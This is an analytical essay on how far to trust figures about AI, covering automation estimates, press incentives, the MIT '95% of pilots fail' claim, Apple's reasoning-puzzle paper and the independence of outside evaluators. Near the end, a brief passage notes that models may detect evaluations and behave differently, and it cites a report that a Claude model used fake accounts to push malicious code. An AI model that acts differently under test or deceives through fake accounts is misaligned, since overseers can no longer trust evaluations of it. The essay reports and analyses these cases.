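*Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey Global Institute report (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* gives a much smaller number, but for jobs lost by 2030 rather than hours that could be automated. *Consulting's AI Workforce Paradox* nonetheless treats the two as rival estimates and emphasizes the nearly tenfold gap.

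| Source | What it estimates | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | US work hours that existing technology could in theory automate | 57% |
| Forrester | US jobs that generative AI will strongly influence by 2030 | 20% |
| Forrester | US jobs lost to AI and automation by 2030 | 6.1% |

Yee and colleagues got the 57% by splitting about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, working out which abilities each activity needs, and comparing these with what machines can do, including machines that have only worked in a laboratory. Software accounts for 44 percentage points and robots for the other 13. Yee and colleagues state that the figure is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades.

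Both numbers could be right. Suppose that by 2030 employers automate only 10.7% of the hours they could, and cut jobs in proportion. Then the share of jobs lost is

$$0.57 \times 0.107 \approx 0.061,$$

which is Forrester's forecast.

Yee and colleagues may still disagree with Forrester. They also write that AI and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in economic value by 2030, which they calculate by adding up the wages for the hours that employers would automate in a middling scenario. American wages total between $10 trillion and $12 trillion a year, so employers in that scenario would automate around a quarter of paid work, measured by its cost. That is much more than Forrester seems to expect, though an employer can automate hours without cutting jobs.

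Forrester defends its low forecast of job losses by pointing to productivity. According to Channel Dive, it argues that US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since ChatGPT appeared, against 1.8% before, and would have to grow much faster if AI were replacing people on a large scale. This is reasonable evidence about the present, but weaker evidence about 2030. Forrester more than doubled its forecast of jobs lost to generative AI, from 2.4 million in 2023 to 5.17 million, after the technology improved, and AI has improved a great deal again since then.

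Little of the gap comes from the firms' interests, as far as anyone can tell from the reports. McKinsey's partners pay for the McKinsey Global Institute's research, without money from clients or governments. The partners profit when companies buy AI projects, so a figure in the trillions suits them, but the report does state its definitions. An interest is more likely to affect which quantity a firm puts first, and McKinsey led with what machines could do instead of what employers will probably do with them.

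Definitions are often lost when claims are repeated. Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*, kept the distinction between hours and jobs in the headline. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (2025) dropped "in theory" and wrote that AI and robots "are now capable" of doing more than half of all work hours. Forrester misstated its own forecast in the press release *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, which has AI accounting for "6% of total US job losses, equating to 10.4 million roles". If 10.4 million were 6% of job losses, total losses would be about 173 million, roughly the number of jobs in the country.

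Comparing figures in different units can also produce errors. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) describes a "hundredfold difference" between McKinsey's older estimate that AI could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy and the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.5% productivity gain over a decade. The world economy produces about $110 trillion a year, so $4.4 trillion is 4% of it. The difference is closer to eightfold, and even that figure compares a potential gain with a predicted one.

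Consultants do sometimes publish evidence that expectations of AI were too high. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the past year, about double the share who then reported that it had. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, cite a larger gap in a survey by the bank UBS, in which 84% of firms expected to be using AI in production at scale within a year, and a year later 19% were. Executives' forecasts seem to need a large discount, at least when they concern their own companies' next twelve months.

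### A lesson from bank analysts

Economists have studied a similar conflict at investment banks, where analysts advise investors on shares while their employers earn fees from the companies that issue them. In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared "buy" recommendations for newly listed American companies and found that the shares did worse when the analyst's own bank had handled the offering than when the recommendation came from an outsider. The analysts may still have believed their recommendations. A bank may win a company's business because its analyst already thinks too highly of the company.

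The finding is a good reason to be wary when a consultancy recommends its partner's model, but it is much less useful for judging forecasts of automation. Readers can check an analyst's forecast against the share price within a year or two, but no later outcome will prove that 57% of hours was the wrong estimate of "technical potential". An analyst who wants a company's business also gains only by being optimistic about it, whereas a consultancy can profit from hope, fear or caution. So readers can't use the research to decide whether to adjust a consultancy's number up or down.

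### What newsrooms reward

A reporter may have only a few hours to write about a 50-page study, and an outlet that waits a week will lose readers to those that published sooner. Reporters who cover AI also need interviews and early access to new models, which a company can give to friendlier reporters instead. Competition for readers doesn't always favour the companies, though, because mass unemployment and total failure both make better headlines than a small, inconclusive survey.

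An older study clearly showed journalists' dependence on companies for news. The Reuters Institute at Oxford examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets in 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. The share may be quite different today, because that was four years before ChatGPT and coverage of lawsuits, layoffs and safety has grown since.

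News publishers also have money at stake in AI. Some license their articles to AI companies and others sue them. The Tow Center at Columbia University keeps a public list of both, introduced in Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). A publisher with a licence might prefer its AI partner to prosper. A lawsuit's effect on a publisher's incentives is harder to guess. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its case against OpenAI, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. The Times argues that AI companies use its journalism to build substitutes for that journalism. This argument is stronger if the substitutes are good, so a newspaper making it may want the AI company's product to look capable even if it wants the company to look bad.

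AI companies also give newsrooms money. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft funded a $10 million Lenfest Institute programme, half of it in credits for their software (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). ProPublica and Boston Globe Media have since joined it (Lenfest Institute, 2025). In July 2026, OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits. An OpenAI executive told Axios that such deals serve the company's mission and are not a commercial necessity (*OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). The Lenfest money mostly pays for people who build AI tools, not for reporters who cover AI companies.

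Critics of AI companies have paid for reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include the Future of Life Institute, pays to place journalists in newsrooms for several months. In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profit groups that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) recounts that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC, because the story's reporter was a Tarbell fellow and the institute appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

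OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, since readers should know when a story covers a group that helps pay its reporter. But it objected to the funding, not the accuracy of the reporting. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Tani's outlet, Semafor, had a fellow for a few weeks and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

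If the money has an effect, it is probably on which stories get written. When people who worry about AI pay for a reporter at an outlet that can't afford one, the outlet's coverage could tilt towards risks even if everything the reporter publishes is accurate. Researchers could test this by comparing the subjects that fellows choose with those that other AI reporters at the same outlets choose. They could also compare the subjects a publisher covers before and after it signs a licensing deal.

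### How 5% of companies became 95% of pilots

On August 18, 2025, Fortune published a newsletter headlined "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". The report, *The GenAI Divide*, came from NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. The report's lead author was Aditya Challapally, who later complained that executives praise AI tools nobody uses.

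The headline was wrong about what the report had counted. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into a custom AI tool for a particular task, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had successfully put one to use, as Wiblin (2026) explains. So among those that ran a pilot, the success rate was

$$\frac{5}{20} = 25\%.$$

The other 80% of organisations had never run a pilot, and the 95% figure includes them all as failures. To succeed, a tool also had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so one that only broke even in that time would fail.

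Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), the Fortune article, repeated the mistake from the report itself when it quoted the phrase "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". The article also says that tools bought from specialist vendors succeed about 67% of the time and tools built in-house succeed a third as often, or about 22%. No mix of those two rates can average 5%, the success rate implied by 95% failure, so "success" must have meant different things in the different figures. The article didn't explain this, and its only interview about the report was with the report's lead author.

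Estrada's Fortune article also got the sample wrong, reporting 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. The researchers had held 52 interviews, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) printed the correct numbers the next day. Two days after that, Kahn's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) repeated Fortune's incorrect numbers. Estrada's article still had them in May 2026.

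Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews alone. If so, it represents two or three companies, out of about ten that had run a pilot. Three successes in ten have a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 65%, so the corrected figure of 25% is hardly more informative than the original 5%. The companies also weren't a random sample.

All four authors worked on AI agents: an MIT professor, a postdoctoral researcher, a product manager at Microsoft and the founder of a startup. They blamed the failures partly on tools that can't learn or remember, recommended agent systems as the answer and named NANDA as one of the best routes to them. Many people who thought AI was overhyped were therefore quoting AI developers who had a reason to find existing products inadequate. Kahn warned readers about this incentive but noted that there was no sign NANDA had skewed its results.

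Wiblin also has an interest. He works for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the dangers of powerful AI and so has a reason to dispute the idea that AI doesn't work. Anyone can check his division, but he overstates how hard the report was to get. He says it wasn't publicly available anywhere when the story took off, and that the official link led to a form asking for personal details. Virtualization Review directed readers to a public copy within a day, so a reporter willing to wait that long could have read it.

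Most readers didn't read beyond the number. Estrada and Kahn explained that the report mainly blamed how companies used AI, not the quality of the models, but neither mentioned that staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used tools such as ChatGPT for work. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies fell that week, and Kahn describes investors reading only the headlines. Sam Altman had also just called AI startups a bubble, so it isn't clear how much of the fall the report caused.

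Early criticism of the MIT NANDA report did little to stop others from citing it. Within weeks, Futuriom objected in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) that the report never showed where the 95% came from. Forrester still cited "MIT researchers" in its 2026 jobs forecast for the claim that generative AI hadn't yet improved profits. The consultant who accused bigger firms of a conflict of interest over Google also cited the report, repeating the 95% without any caveat. By then, people with the opposite view could also cite a famous university. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, notes that a Wharton report in October 2025 put the share of enterprises already making a positive return on generative AI at 75%.

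### Reporters who checked

Other journalists have exposed false claims well before the authorities acted. The Information reported in 2022 that the shopping app Nate relied on people to complete many of its supposedly automated purchases, about three years before prosecutors charged its founder. In a smaller example, Forlini recorded the scores that OpenAI kept changing after it launched GPT-6 Astra.

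Some newsrooms also test AI products themselves. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes several attempts. The BBC found that AI tools often distorted the content of its articles. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as better at visual reasoning, and the Tow Center saw a slight improvement at working out where, when and by whom a photo was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat, which tested only the location, found GPT-5 significantly worse than an older OpenAI model. Both results could be right, since the tasks differ, but a reporter couldn't tell from OpenAI's general claim which model to use for either task.

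Tests like these go out of date with each new model, and a newsroom that pays for one can't stop its rivals from quoting the result. The Columbia Journalism Review article calls for news organisations to share the cost. In a workshop with 23 journalists, researchers at Northwestern University identified six tasks that a common test might cover, including fact-checking and summarising. But they found that newsrooms do these tasks so differently that it would be hard to write one test for all of them.

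## Do critics of AI have reasons to misstate what it can do?

A reporter who can't afford to test a model will often call an outside expert. Some of these experts say AI is weaker than companies claim, and some say it is strong enough to be dangerous. Others are academics who have tested it. Few of them sell AI models, but all can gain from giving one answer instead of another.

### What doubters and worriers gain

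People who say AI is weak can earn money from books, talks and newsletters. Many of their readers presumably subscribe because they already have doubts, so a writer who praised the latest model might lose some of them. A well-known critic also has past statements to defend. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the scientist and author Gary Marcus traces his central argument back to 1998. He argues that neural networks tend to break down on problems unlike the ones they learned from. But someone who sincerely believed this would also have repeated it for decades, so consistency is poor evidence of an ulterior motive.

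People who warn that AI is dangerous depend on donations, grants and the attention of politicians. A group founded to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to raise money if it announced that the catastrophe was unlikely. Many advocates also think that a false alarm does far less harm than a missed danger. That is a good reason to demand safeguards for a model with a 5% chance of helping someone build a weapon, but it doesn't justify saying that the model can help.

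There is little direct evidence that these rewards change what either group says. The Tow Center's *Traps of Styles and Tactics*, a 2016 report on technology criticism, quotes a complaint that the writer Evgeny Morozov distorted opponents' arguments in ways that tempted them to reply in public, which brought everyone more attention. The complaint concerns only one writer and predates ChatGPT by years, and the same report calls such criticism an important corrective to stories about heroic founders.

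Some evidence suggests that groups studying AI's dangers don't always exaggerate its abilities or risks. METR studies whether AI could become dangerous, yet it published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. It also agreed that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low.

A researcher could get better evidence of bias by collecting every specific claim a critic made about AI's abilities over two years. If most of the false claims favoured the critic's usual view, that would suggest bias, but it wouldn't show whether the bias was deliberate. The same check would work on a developer's blog.

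### Criticism that repeats the advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argues that critics can spread a company's hype by taking it at face value. In You're Doing It Wrong, Vinsel (2021) called this "criti-hype". A company says its product will transform society, and a critic agrees but says the change will be terrible. Readers of both come away believing that the product is extremely powerful.

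Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta attracts investors by suggesting that its technology is extremely good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns the public about Meta's mind control therefore repeats the sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to claims that AI could wipe out humanity. Critics benefit too, because warning about a world-changing technology seems more important than warning about a mediocre one.

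Vinsel's argument explains how people who dislike a company can end up spreading its false claims. It doesn't show that any particular claim is false, so someone who suspects criti-hype still has to check the original claim. Critics who dismissed Claude Mythos Preview as marketing, for example, were wrong about its ability to build exploits. A warning about future systems may also be independent of what companies say about their current ones.

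### Ten points behind the best model

Academics need publications, citations and grants, and a fashionable subject helps with all three. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that scholars who publicly condemn technology's harms often study hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. Broad conclusions can also attract attention. The claim "AI fails at diagnosis" will probably reach more readers than one that names the old model tested and lists its settings.

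In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best available AI. They searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They then compared the ECI of the strongest model in each paper with that of the best model publicly available when the test took place.

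The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available ECI rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, with a 95% interval of 3.75 to 4.45.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor could process the full text of 4,757 papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Suppose a team tested a model with an ECI of 138 when the best available score was 140, a true gap of 2 points. If the assumed date is six months too late and the best score had reached 146 by then, the calculated gap is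 8 points.

Assuming that tests took place on the day of publication raises the median gap to 14.84 points, while assuming they took place a year earlier lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. This would fit a typical delay of about a year between testing and publication. But these papers aren't typical, since 28% of medical papers stated a date and only 5% of coding papers did. The evidence that academic tests lag is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they lag by ten points.

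Many papers identify the tested model only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor counted this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. When they instead guessed the version partly from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01.

They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts made class-level claims, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Both researchers labelled a sample of papers by hand to correct the AI model's errors. Using only one researcher's labels would have given an estimate of 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the researcher. Class-level claims can also be favorable to AI, such as "AI shows promise in tutoring". They may be reasonable when based on tests of many leading models, but the study counts them the same way as claims based on one weak model.

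Readers often can't find the test conditions. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether the mode was on, though that setting alone can more than double a score.

If academics choose weak models because they want AI to fail, papers with negative findings should lag further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor made this prediction in advance, but the data did not confirm it. Negative papers lagged 0.29 points less than positive ones, with an interval from 0.79 less to 0.20 more. This counts against a simple explanation based on researchers' motives, especially since weaker models fail more often, which could have produced the predicted pattern even if every researcher were neutral.

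The test can't rule out every kind of pessimism, because a researcher who wanted a bad result could use a good model with a poor prompt, which wouldn't affect the model's ECI. The AI model that labelled papers as positive or negative also agreed with the human labels slightly less often than the study's standard required.

Gringras and Salahshoor have interests of their own. Salahshoor belongs to an AI safety group, and people who worry about powerful AI may welcome evidence that academics underrate it. They also promote a reporting checklist they wrote. But they say they aren't accusing individual researchers of bad faith, and they published a prediction that failed. They didn't rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a better model.

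### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), whose findings people on both sides soon overstated. The researchers gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the best-known puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

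"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which disks are moved between pegs. The models had to list every move without running any code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. The models also began to write less reasoning near the point of failure, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the correct procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Apple had no leading reasoning model at the time, so it had some reason to welcome this result, but nothing suggests that this affected the experiment.

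*Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* quotes a post with 12 million views announcing that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models don't reason at all. According to the article, the research itself was fine if people presented it accurately. Marcus called Apple's paper "pretty devastating" to language models.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that some of Apple's puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without leaving certain people together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program to solve the 15-disk version, the models nearly always wrote a correct one,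 though he ran few trials.

Claude Opus wrote most of the rebuttal, which Lawsen had meant as a joke. In *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Kellogg (2025) quotes him saying that what he intended as "obvious satire" looked like the work that other people submit seriously. Marcus then dismissed the rebuttal as an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. It did contain errors, but it correctly identified the impossible puzzles as a flaw in Apple's test. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by a Spanish team, noted them too.

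Apple's researchers later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained that these need a boat for four and are "less suitable" for testing planning, which understates the problem, since the puzzles as originally set had no solution. Their main finding still held, because the models had mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

The output limit doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi failures either. At about 10 tokens a move, eight disks need roughly 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The list of moves wouldn't exceed the limit until 13 disks, and Apple's researchers dropped those cases as well. In the revised version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around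 move 40.

Small errors could account for much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chances of solving five and eight disks are

$$0.99^{31} \approx 73\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{255} \approx 8\%.$$

A sharp drop in the score therefore doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. But a constant error rate doesn't quite fit Apple's results. A first mistake around move 40 implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. The models apparently made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles.

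The Spanish replication also found that the models' performance collapsed at eight disks, even after the team split the puzzle into smaller parts. But The Decoder reports that the team blamed the design of the tasks and prompts as well as the models' reasoning.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether a model should be allowed to use tools. Shojaee and colleagues compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam that tests whether students understand the method, even though software could give the answer. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, who reproduced some of Apple's results for *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, asked why anyone should judge a language model alone when products such as ChatGPT can run code, as The Decoder recounts. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, likened the puzzles to the many other trick questions that expose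 failings in language models. A company buying software should care about what the whole system can do, while a scientist studying how models reason has good reason to take the tools away. A test of the model alone shouldn't be used to judge the whole system, or vice versa.

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a 20-disk puzzle with more than a million moves. They made a separate request for each move and repeated it until one answer was several votes ahead of any other. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, there is only one likely wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of four votes. The wrong answer then wins with probability

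$$\frac{0.01^4}{0.99^4 + 0.01^4} \approx \frac{1}{96{,}000{,}000},$$

so the whole solution has about a 99% chance of being free of errors. Small models without a reasoning mode were good enough. This shows that language models can carry out very long procedures inside a well-designed system. It doesn't show that a model can do so unaided, because the researchers had designed the steps and the voting.

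Newer models still had trouble when they worked alone. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Accuracy fell sharply, often by more than half, once the puzzles passed a certain size. Utsho and colleagues treat abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching instead of real reasoning, but by their own formula for compounding errors, a small, steady error rate would also produce an abrupt drop. Their tests also came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so they don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

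### Predictions and changes of mind

Marcus was fairly careful about the Apple paper itself. He told readers that many people also fail with eight disks, which weakens the paper's argument, and replied that we should expect computers to be more reliable than people. His claim that Claude could hardly ever solve eight disks was specific and matched Apple's data.

His larger prediction is much harder to check. He wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote", without giving a date or a test. He also wrote that language models can at best make up for their weaknesses by writing code. If a language model that writes and runs its own programs can one day do most office work, his opponents would say that he had underestimated language models, and he could reply that the ordinary code had made them reliable. To make a public bet,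 both sides would have had to agree in advance whether such a system would prove him wrong.

The title of Marcus's 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" could also mislead readers. Anyone who took it to mean that AI would soon stop improving was wrong, as the steady rise in the ECI shows. Marcus says he was disputing a narrower claim, that training ever larger models on ever more data would be enough. He argues that Microsoft's chief executive later conceded that it would not be.

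In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a testable prediction, saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. It didn't replace them, and in 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing, though not the direction. Hinton worked part-time for Google when he made the prediction, so it isn't an example of a safety advocate exaggerating. He became one of the best-known people warning about AI in 2023, when he left Google and said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. His change of mind is some evidence that he wasn't just sticking to his past statements, but it doesn't show that his new view is right.

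### Less money and less access

Critics and academics have far fewer resources than the companies they write about. Even Apple's researchers had only outside access to most of the closed models. Lawsen said he couldn't afford enough trials. Gringras and Salahshoor switched from the AI model they had planned to use, partly because another cost about 7% as much per token. They warn that researchers whose grants don't cover access to leading models may have to test older, free ones, and they suggest that funders pay for that access. They didn't measure how much of the gap this would close.

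A small budget is a good reason to test an old model, but it doesn't excuse leaving out which model it was, because writing "GPT-4o mini" instead of "AI" in an abstract costs nothing. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the most important details (the exact version, whether reasoning was on and how widely the conclusion applies) would take about two sentences to report.

Critics have also found errors that companies had little reason to publicise. Singh and colleagues uncovered the private testing behind some Arena scores, and Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic had stopped repeating a warning about its biology tests. Both findings were useful whatever the critics stood to gain, because other people could check them.

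## What makes an outside evaluator's findings credible?

Almost nobody can find out for themselves how well an unreleased model breaks into servers, so people rely on *outside evaluators*, organizations that test AI systems and don't build or sell them. Readers can learn more about an evaluator's credibility from a few facts than from the label "independent": who chose it, who pays it, what it can see, who decided what it would examine, and whether the developer can edit or block its findings or drop it afterwards.

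The best evidence that the answers matter comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. Strict rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

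Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly split 473 plants into two roughly equal groups and left one under the old system. In the other group, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

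Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

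The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Under it, 39% of the particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the change in reporting can't be explained by more honest auditors joining the new system.

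Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because without repeat checks a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen, and checks are less effective if auditors can win business by being lenient. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment and repeat checks part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

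### What carries over to AI

The same audit firm gave different answers depending on who had chosen it, who paid it and whether anyone would check its work, which is a good reason to ask these questions about AI evaluators too. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs from pollution in several ways.

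Random repeat checks would be fairly easy to copy. Suppose an evaluator distorted ten results, and a second team repeated a random fifth of its tests. The chance that the second team would miss all ten is about

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%.$$

Accuracy bonuses would be harder to apply to AI testing. Pollution auditors all use the same equipment and procedures, but two honest AI testers can get very different scores from the same model because they chose different scaffolds or token budgets. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching the results of a second team that repeated the test, both teams could be rewarded for using the same weak setup. For tests of dangerous abilities, it would make more sense to penalise an evaluator only when the second team got a much higher score from the model.

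Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while only a few organisations can test the most powerful models and only a few companies build them. A regulator could still pick a qualified evaluator at random each time a new model is ready. The plants also had good reason to take honest audits seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment, whereas AI evaluators can't shut anything down.

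Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters only on that day. AI models that can detect tests may likewise behave differently during them, which limits what any evaluator can certify. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute already disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they detect that they are being evaluated.

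### Five evaluators compared

The table applies some of these questions to five often-quoted evaluators. Four have appeared already, and the fifth, Artificial Analysis, is a company that ranks models and sells data about them.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it tests | What a developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, but not leading AI developers, according to METR | Public models, and internal systems by invitation | Access, and some of what METR publishes about internal matters |
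| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Public models, and unreleased ones by agreement | Access before release |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | Public models, and unreleased ones by agreement | Access before release |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissions, some from AI developers | Mostly public models | Money for commissioned work, and sometimes the test questions |
| Artificial Analysis | Customers for its data | Mostly public models | Access before release |

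In general, **the evaluators with the most access depend most on the developer's goodwill**. An evaluator that tests public models needs very little from the developer. Epoch AI could check eight developers' science scores without asking any of them, and CAISI could do the same with Chinese models that anyone can download. A developer that disliked the results couldn't dismiss either evaluator. But these evaluators see only what a customer sees, so they can't assess an unreleased model or how well a developer monitors its own systems. METR has seen far more inside Anthropic than a customer could, and it needed Anthropic's permission to do so.

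The two government bodies partly escape this problem. Taxpayers fund them whatever they find, and a developer that stopped cooperating with one would attract attention. This independence helped make the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview a valuable check on Anthropic's claims. But governments have their own interests, and either one could be reluctant to embarrass a company it hopes will invest in its country.

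How much an evaluator's funding affects its credibility depends on the claim. A donor who fears powerful AI might welcome a finding that a model is dangerous, while a customer of Artificial Analysis mostly wants to know which model to buy. METR's financial independence from Anthropic doesn't make it neutral about whether AI is risky.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. An Epoch AI contractor complained in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about the funding.

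According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

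Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and got an answer in time for the o3 announcement. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said in reply to the contractor's post that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. But Epoch AI acknowledged that, even under the contract, it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

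None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu described the 50 held-back problems as a way to verify scores independently, but they weren't ready when OpenAI announced its result. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on that set.

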